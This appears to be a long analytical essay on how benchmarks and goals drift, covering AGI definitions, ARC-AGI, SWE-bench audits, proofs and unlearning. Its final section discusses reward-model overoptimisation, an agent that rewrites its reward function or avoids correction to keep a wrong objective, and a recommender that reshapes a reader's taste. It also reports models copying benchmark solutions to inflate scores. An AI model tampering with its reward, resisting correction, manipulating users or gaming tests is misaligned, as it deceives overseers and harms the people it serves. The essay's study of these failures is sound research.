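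The ARC-AGI tests are a clearer example of rising standards because the goal behind them is written down. François Chollet, who created the first test, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knows. In his test, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. Models did very badly at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set of grid puzzles in 2025 and a third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions.

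People can solve all of those environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model at the release was 0.50%, and an early version of the paper gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37%. So a model that had almost perfected the original puzzles scored close to zero on the new ones. This could be because its skill at the puzzles was not the general ability to learn that Chollet was after, because the new test also requires other things that models lacked, such as exploring and planning, or both. Either way, Chollet's definition stayed the same while the tests changed, and replacing a measure that no longer works is the usual remedy for drift.

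On 3 September 2026, about six months after the new test's release, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because the model was tested with two different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score came from a standard harness that doesn't depend on which company made the model, while the higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a long task.

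The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, while OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a missing ability, such as when a model relies on a huge working memory because it can't form lasting memories. Someone who shares that worry will prefer the 62.7% figure, but a company choosing a tool would sensibly look at the higher score, just as it would let an employee use a notebook. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI on the basis of either score.

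On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, describes Huang's claim as closer to marketing than measurement. It also accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then switching to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

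If Forrester means the bet that Marcus made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, the ten requirements are older than the definition. Marcus would then have two standards rather than one that moved, which is still a problem because he can cite whichever one the latest machine hasn't met. The scores published with Hendrycks's definition stop at GPT-5, so they don't show whether Astra would meet it.

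Some sceptics haven't changed their position. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) repeat their earlier book's claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour keeps changing in ways that past data can't capture, so nobody can build an adequate model of it for a computer to run. They attribute high benchmark scores largely to contaminated training data and flawed tests. Their argument implies that machines will keep failing in open-ended, changing surroundings. People can watch for such failures, but no fixed benchmark could confirm the prediction.

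### Giving up the goal openly

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, would rather abandon the concept of AGI than argue about it. They say people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive the tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so by their account he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

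They then go through well-known definitions of AGI and reject them all. They argue that definitions based on human abilities aren't general, and that nobody with finite resources could build a system that did well in every computable environment. They list OpenAI's definition twice, crediting it once to OpenAI and once to researchers at DeepMind. They reject it first because it isn't really general and then because nobody could assess it.

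Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected the premise behind this proposal, replying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real brain has enough of any of these.

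This proposal is much closer to an open revision than anything else in the debate, because it comes with a new name and reasons for the change, and it clearly isn't a claim that the old goal has been reached. It is stricter in that matching people is no longer enough, but looser in that the system doesn't have to be good at everything at once. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful, so a critic still can't say exactly what would count as failing. They also say that the new goal points towards self-supervised learning and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change), methods LeCun has long championed. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but researchers choosing a new goal may more easily see the merits of one that suits their own work.

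### Weaker than what?

Chen and colleagues' standard is strictly weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues'. A system with full marks in all ten abilities would surely meet it, but by Chen and colleagues' argument, models with large gaps in long-term memory meet it too. The standard is almost certainly weaker than the definition in OpenAI's charter as well, because it doesn't require a system to be autonomous or to do better work than people. Chen and colleagues disagree with both stricter definitions and argued in print for leaving these requirements out, but nobody has shown that they ever held either definition.

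Lenient and strict definitions have existed side by side throughout, so the dates don't show a steady loosening either. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that machines had already achieved generality. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues published their much stricter test, on which GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored 27%. Chen and colleagues published their easier standard within months of that test.

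The $100 billion threshold is the closest case to a measure replacing a goal. It is a different test from the charter's definition, not a weaker one, because a system could meet the definition and earn less, or earn more and be useless outside one trade. If the report is accurate, the two companies used profit as a stand-in for valuable work, although the two are only loosely related. But they did this to settle ownership, and there is no sign that OpenAI's researchers began to pursue profit instead of intelligence.

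The later definitions based on people reflect only a disagreement with Legg and Hutter's formula, because making the formula easier would not produce them. The formula ranks agents across every computable environment and sets no threshold, whereas the later definitions cover what humans can do and set one.

All this makes it doubtful that there was ever one agreed property to replace. Psychologists have a candidate, the common factor that Boring thought lay behind people's scores on intelligence tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting that work. Hendrycks and colleagues did consult it, and their results show why it may not apply to machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories. A single number for general intelligence describes a machine with such uneven abilities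 much less well than it describes a person.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that researchers should stop asking whether a model is intelligent. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that a higher score on one did not reliably mean a higher score on the other. They propose measuring generality directly, as average performance over a broad set of tasks, taking account of how success falls as tasks get harder. This reverses the proposal of Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to keep "intelligence" and drop "general". But someone has to choose the tasks, and a set that includes physical tasks such as cooking will give a different result from one limited to typing.

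João's account therefore fits AGI poorly, because it applies only where people shared an earlier goal. It fits better if one breaks the goal into separate abilities. Researchers can test whether a system remembers what it learned last week, copes when someone changes the rules, or holds back when the evidence is thin, whatever anyone calls AGI. If a model's makers announced general intelligence and stopped testing for these abilities, it would be easy to say which goals they had dropped.

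Even a detailed definition leaves choices open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems tested so far don't meet the well-educated-adult standard. It adds that the definition never states whether performing well when prompted is enough, which is what Chen and colleagues and their critics dispute in their argument about the Oracle of Delphi. An expert panel asked to verify that OpenAI had reached AGI would face the same question. Even after months of testing, its members would have to decide which of these definitions the two companies had meant before they could give an answer.

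## Which failure do coding, mathematics and unlearning benchmarks show?

Programmers have a much clearer goal than people who argue about AGI. Someone who reports a bug wants it fixed without breaking the rest of the program, and can usually tell whether that has happened. So if a coding benchmark goes wrong, people should be able to say what it no longer measures. This is harder in mathematics, where people want more than one thing from a proof, and harder still when a company promises to erase someone's data from an AI model, because even experts disagree about what erasure means.

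### How SWE-bench marks a repair

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether AI models can repair real software. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, and the patch must pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

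The tests are used to judge whether a repair works, but programmers wrote them to check one particular repair, not to grade other people's attempts. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 that looked fair. AI companies began quoting scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

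In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

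These percentages apply only to problems that a good model kept failing, but they imply that at least 82 of the full 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and failed those 82 would score no more than 83.6%. The flawed problems made little difference to comparisons while models were still failing most of the benchmark, but with the best score at 80.9%, they could determine which model ranked first.

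OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the problem description didn't mention it.

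A test with a narrow requirement can therefore come to measure something other than coding skill. A model may fail the "get_annotation" problem only because it picked another name, or pass because it remembers the original code. As models learn more of the answers, rising scores reflect exposure to the benchmark more and skill less. This is metric drift because the meaning of the score changed while OpenAI and its competitors still wanted models that could repair software.

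Landgrebe and Smith treat the audit as an example of Goodhart's law. That fits companies that tune their models to a benchmark, but the measure can also drift when nobody is targeting it. The projects are public and developers train models on public code, so models can learn the answers.

### The replacement fails too

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

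An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the set. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

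According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models raised their scores by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified also has tests that accept bad patches. OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find these tests because it looked at problems a model had failed. A project called SWE-ABS wrote stricter tests for the benchmark's problems. They rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best AI agents it examined.

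Some of the flaws lower the scores and others raise them. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably use the audits to argue that high scores are poor evidence of ability. But the audits don't show that models are bad at programming, because a test that rejects correct repairs makes a model look worse than it is.

### Would anyone accept the patch?

The maintainers of a software project decide which changes go into it, so their judgment can serve as an audit measure. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a change to a project.) METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

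The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers.

METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which each model's success rate fell to half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones, because few of the tasks were very short or very long. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism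 as a human programmer normally can.

Only some of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches are evidence of drift. If a patch doesn't solve the problem or breaks other code, the tests have failed to measure what they were supposed to. If it works but is untidy, the tests may be accurate and the maintainer may want more than working software. Maintainers can also reject a patch for reasons that have little to do with its code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by AI agents, which found that both social and technical factors led to rejections.

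A newer benchmark makes the stricter goal explicit. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have shown they can write correct code, and that the question now is whether they can write good code. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task defining what they would accept. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8's code behaved correctly but failed because a later change to the program could easily break it. When the benchmark was released in June 2026, that model scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with only 13.4%.

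Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent, so it gains if buyers care about code quality and its agent writes good code. But the new goal is harder to meet than the old one, and the company announced the change, gave a reason and used a new name. It also tried to fix the old tests' flaws. For example, its grader can adapt a test to a patch that uses a different function name.

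The correctness of a patch is also vaguer than "the bug is gone". Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, examined 90 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They checked the patches against stricter tests and written rules, and classed 55 as wrong. But for 32 of those, an AI model that reread the original reports judged that the user may never have asked for what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI to review code, but their results don't favor such reviewers, since even the best setting they tried accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

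Most people would still agree about whether a program crashes, so OpenAI could find the faults in two benchmarks, one it had helped create and one it had recommended, and other developers could build replacements. None of the three signs of substitution appears here. In particular, nobody dismissed a better measure as irrelevant.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

Mathematicians want to know which statements are true and why. They rarely had to choose between the two, because whoever found a proof normally understood it. In his essay on Latent Self-Expression, João reports that at a 2026 symposium at Stanford, the mathematician Terence Tao divided the work into producing a proof, checking it and then digesting it. Digesting a proof means simplifying it until mathematicians can teach it and other people can use the idea. AI is improving quickly at producing and checking proofs, but Tao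 called digestion "subjective and human-paced".

João adds that in the same month an AI model produced a valid proof for a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Specialists can study a single proof closely, but a model could write far more than they have time to read. Suppose a company published 700 machine-written manuscripts, each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof guarantees only the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the manuscript's claim in ordinary mathematical language. If a specialist needed two weeks to read each manuscript, reading them all would take about 27 years of work.

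João fears that "mathematical knowledge" will come to mean a stock of provable theorems. AI could then supply more of this knowledge than ever while the next generation of mathematicians inherits less mathematics that it understands.

The number of theorems proved could hardly be anyone's goal, because a simple program can prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on without end. The solution to Erdős's problem attracted attention because the question had been open for decades. Mathematicians have always wanted verified answers to such questions for their own sake. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface, checking far more cases than a person could. Many mathematicians disliked the proof but eventually accepted that it had settled the question.

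The geometer William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true. He thought it arose because people wanted understanding as well as the answer. The disagreement about what mathematics is for therefore long predates today's AI models.

Mathematicians often rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't studied, and they could use a machine's theorem as a step in a proof of their own. João's claim that a proof nobody digests is "correct and inert" therefore goes too far, though they would miss any new method hidden in the machine's proof.

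Whether the measure has drifted depends on a person's goal. A proof checked in Lean is at least as good a guide as a human proof for someone who wants to know what is true. Although neither person's goal has changed, the number of proofs is now a worse guide for someone who wants understanding, because a new proof no longer means that at least one person understands it.

Substitution would require more, such as a university that promoted mathematicians by the number of theorems they had verified and stopped asking whether they could explain them. João warns of such a change but gives no example. An annual audit could help people notice if it happened. A mathematical society could pick 20 machine-written proofs at random and ask specialists to explain the main idea of each to graduate students, who would then try to apply it to a different problem.

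### When erasing becomes not mentioning

European Union law gives people the right, in some circumstances, to make a company erase their personal data. Removing data from a trained language model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training spreads each document's influence across billions of numbers. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which is very expensive. Researchers call the cheaper alternatives machine unlearning.

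Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the goal an exact form. Let D be the training data, F the part to be erased, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

and the formula must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. It has the same shape as differential privacy. If ε is zero, no test of any kind can distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw the data.

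Guo and colleagues could guarantee this for some simple models. Nobody has a practical way to prove it for an ordinary large language model after training, so researchers test its answers. For a benchmark called *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created 200 fictional authors and 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on this material and tried to make them forget some of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers could also train a model without the material about the forgotten ones and compare its answers with those of the unlearned model. This comparison is close to the strict goal, but it covers only a limited set of questions.

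A model can do well on an unlearning benchmark by learning to withhold the answers. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, made simple, harmless changes to several popular benchmarks and found that supposedly forgotten information was sometimes still available. In other cases, unlearning had done far more damage to information the models were meant to retain than the original scores suggested. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also found that much of the suppressed material could be recovered.

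In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. They argue that neither can do everything lawmakers may hope for. A model trained without a woman's medical records might still infer her illness from other facts about her.

Suppression can be enough for a publisher, which may only care that a model never reproduces its novels. But a person who asks for her data to be erased wants it removed from the model. If, because its model passed a benchmark, a company tells her that her data is erased, it has replaced erasure with a weaker goal and still calls it erasure. Erasure is possible, unlike the privacy goal that differential privacy replaced, because the company can retrain its model without her data. The argument for settling for suppression is about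 the cost of retraining.

Among researchers, though, the evidence suggests a poor measure more than a changed goal. The critics compared the benchmarks with the original idea of removal, and other researchers responded by testing the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, checks whether each measure distinguishes models that have the relevant knowledge from models that lack it. Researchers would have had no reason to check this if they had redefined unlearning as a good score.

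European regulators haven't adopted the weaker goal either. The European Data Protection Board wrote in a December 2024 opinion that an AI model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's personal data from it is insignificant. Evaluators have to consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use, not just a fixed list of questions. The opinion concerns anonymity rather than requests for erasure, but a company that applied the same standard to those requests couldn't rely on a benchmark alone. Unlearning could still become a case of substitution if companies made such claims and nobody checked them.

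### How often anyone defined the property

In all these cases, critics could compare the measure with an earlier idea of what it was for. To find out how often benchmark designers say what their benchmarks are for, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

Roughly four in five of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, which is better than Wallach and colleagues' complaints might suggest, but around a hundred had none. Nearly half of these definitions were contested, because experts disagree about what terms such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" mean. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a real difference from chance.

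Even if a definition is contested, an outsider can use it later to check whether a team has changed its mind. If there is no definition, people may start treating the benchmark as the definition without deciding to.

### Do "safe" and "aligned" have a standard?

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that this danger is greatest for safety and alignment (making an AI system act in accordance with human values). According to the paper, AI researchers spent most of the field's history asking whether machines could behave intelligently, and used tasks whose success criteria were settled in advance, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bird. They now also ask whether machines can be intelligent while remaining aligned, interpretable and safe. The paper argues that people have to construct the standards for those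 properties through deliberation, and will keep renegotiating them.

They conclude that decades of success with benchmarks for ability are no evidence that benchmarks for safety will work. Developers may make rapid progress on whichever measure becomes popular first, before anyone has shown that it tracks what people care about.

In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that some reasonable criteria for fairness conflict. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and the tool flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In another group of 100, 20 will reoffend, and it flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the tool catches 80% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who won't reoffend in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). More data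 can't show which kind of equality matters most.

But once people have chosen one, it is straightforward to measure. Safety can often be divided in the same way, into a decision and a measurement. Whether someone can extract a woman's address from a model is a fact about the model, but people have to decide how small the chance must be before a company may release it. Regulators do the same when they decide how much risk to allow in a new medicine and then count the patients it harms.

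Task success also depends more on deliberation than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. They mention Go, whose rules are fixed before play begins, but people invented those rules. Programming is a harder case for their view, because people agree on whether software works in easy cases but argue about the rest. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, and Shen and colleagues found that it was often unclear what a bug report required.

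Lotfi and colleagues accept that both kinds of question can be stated precisely, and say that what matters is whether the task determines the criteria. But that depends largely on agreement, and people can agree on a standard they have invented. NAEP's reading thresholds came from deliberation as much as any definition of safety does, and they were useful for three decades because the federal government did not change them.

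Their argument is stronger as a warning about adopting a measure before defining the goal. Programmers knew what a working repair was before SWE-bench existed, so they could see where the benchmark went wrong. If developers adopt a benchmark for alignment before they have worked out what alignment requires, the score will fill a gap rather than replace an earlier goal. Law school rankings did the same for applicants who hadn't decided what they wanted from a school. Critics of the alignment benchmark will then have no agreed definition to compare the score with.

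Lotfi and colleagues agree with critics that safety needs metrics, but they object to letting those metrics decide which research succeeds before anyone has validated them. They propose judging work by several sets of criteria at once. They also warn that regulators are starting to write benchmarks into their rules, where a mistaken standard is much harder to revise than in a research field. The European opinion on anonymous models shows one way to avoid this, because it states the outcome people are entitled to and leaves evaluators free to replace a test when it stops working.

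## Can an optimiser change the standard by which it is judged?

In every case so far, people changed the goal. State officials moved pass marks, governments rewrote a hunger target, and two companies negotiated what would count as AGI. Some were under heavy pressure to report success, but they still had to decide to change it. Training also pushes an AI system hard to raise a score, and nobody reviews each step. The system might therefore learn to alter the standard behind its score simply because doing so raises the score.

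### Higher scores, worse answers

The best-measured failure in training is ordinary drift. Because developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a chatbot gives during training, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a chatbot against a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people often enough would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its ratings as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised a chatbot against these smaller models,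 and scored the chatbot's answers with the gold model.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. In one method, the chatbot writes n answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep the one that the smaller model scores highest. The gold score R then followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing from more answers than that makes the selected answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

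A better reward model helps. If a larger one halved β in this example, the peak would double to 2.5. Training the reward model on more data also raised the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal failure. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep favouring longer answers well after the extra length has stopped improving them.

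*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve from the 2022 paper also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises that gain by only about 37%. Their gold model supplied all the preferences, so the result still needs testing with human preferences.

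Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, giving a very capable system a fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because doing great harm takes competence. They also show that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

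In all this work the standard does not change. Gao and colleagues could consult their gold model at any time and see that the answers had got worse. They note that their experiment omits a further gap, between the labels people give and what people want. In an earlier project, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. The people giving feedback were wrong about what the hand had done, but they still wanted it to grasp the ball.

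### An agent that rewrites its reward function

Improving the reward model helps less if the system can change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this possibility in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. A computer program usually calculates the reward, and a capable enough agent might find a way to edit that program.

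The main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, so they intend to give a reward of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. By mistake, they install a reward function with the signs reversed. Visiting the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for diamonds or rocks between −1 and +1.

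An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set the rewards for diamonds and rocks to +1 each and collect everything. If it gets one diamond and two rocks into the goal area, it receives 3 at every step, although the designers intended a reward of −1. Starting with a more accurate reward function would not have prevented this, because the agent could have changed that function too.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent judges each plan by the reward function it has when it makes the plan. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t and Θ_t the reward function in force then. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it gains if a later function gives higher rewards. The redesigned agent, planning at step k, maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). In the grid, its present function gives +1 for each rock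 and −1 for each diamond. Under that function, changing the diamond reward and collecting all three objects scores 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while collecting only the rocks scores 2. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting the function.

But this agent still has the wrong function, and what it does next depends on how it predicts its later behaviour. If it takes into account that a corrected function would make it collect diamonds, it will avoid the user to protect its present function and go on collecting rocks. In this way, the same principle that stops an agent from tampering can make it resist correction. If it instead plans as though its present function will guide its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

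The argument also needs assumptions about the reward function. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, for example, the agent might benefit from changing it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also reward only states of the world, not having a particular reward function. For the agent that protects its function, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

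Another design treats the intended reward function as a fixed fact that the agent must infer from the user's feedback. Corrupting the feedback would only make it less informative. But this agent still gains from learning more, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

These results concern what an agent would gain by tampering if it planned as designed. They don't show that training a large neural network will produce such a planner, or that the designers chose the right function.

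In reward tampering, the agent changes the standard it is judged by, but the designers' goal stays the same. An inspector whom the agent can't influence could discover the problem by counting the diamonds and rocks, just as the inspector in the classroom could hand a child an unfamiliar page. That check would fail if the agent could also change what the inspector wanted to find.

### A reader whose taste changes

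Suppose a news app recommends one article a day for 100 days, and its reader rates how well each article satisfies her on a scale from 0 to 1. She likes careful explanations. Under policy A, the app finds articles that she rates at 0.6, which is the best it can do without changing her taste. Under policy B, it recommends thin, exciting pieces that she rates at 0.3 for the first ten days. Over those ten days she comes to expect less, and she rates the same sort of piece at 0.9 for the remaining 90.

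| | Total of her ratings at the time | Total by her original standard |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 60 |
| Policy B | 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.9 = 84 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 |

An app that maximises her satisfaction will choose B. Its data are accurate, since she really is more satisfied from the eleventh day on. Gao and colleagues could have improved their results with a more accurate reward model, but here a perfect measure of her satisfaction still selects B. Someone could reveal the change in her standard by applying the original one to B's articles, which would give 30. They would need a record of the original standard and a reason to prefer it to her current one.

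*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases formally. The usual model of a decision problem has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads to each new state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the world. If θ_t is the reader's state of mind on day t, the app in the example maximises the sum of R_θt over the 100 days.

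They prove that a system with this objective will influence people if it plans far enough ahead, provided that the change is permanent and the average reward after it exceeds the best average available without it. The reader's ratings average 0.9 after the change and at most 0.6 without it, so B's total eventually overtakes A's. The totals are equal on day 20, when both are 12.

An app that planned less than 20 days ahead would therefore not change her taste. But an app that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, which earns clicks now but loses readers' trust later. Planning further ahead may prevent this. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

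### Whose preferences should count?

A designer could instead change which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding this. The table shows how each applies to the news app, on the assumptions that the reader's taste would have stayed the same without the app and that, by her later standard, she would also have rated B's first ten articles at 0.9.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Choice in the example | Main cost |
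|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each step | B, by 84 to 60 | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she has at the end | B, by 90 to 60 | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | A, by 60 to 30 | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | A, by 60 to 30 | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
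| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | A | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | A, by 0.6 to 0.3 | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | A set that somebody judges to be correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous benefit | All those she could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Not B, if inaction is worth more than 30 by her original standard | Inaction may be the only choice that qualifies |

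Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble the first two rules. Training a recommender on clicks uses the preferences people have at the time. Standard training on human feedback is closer to using their final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

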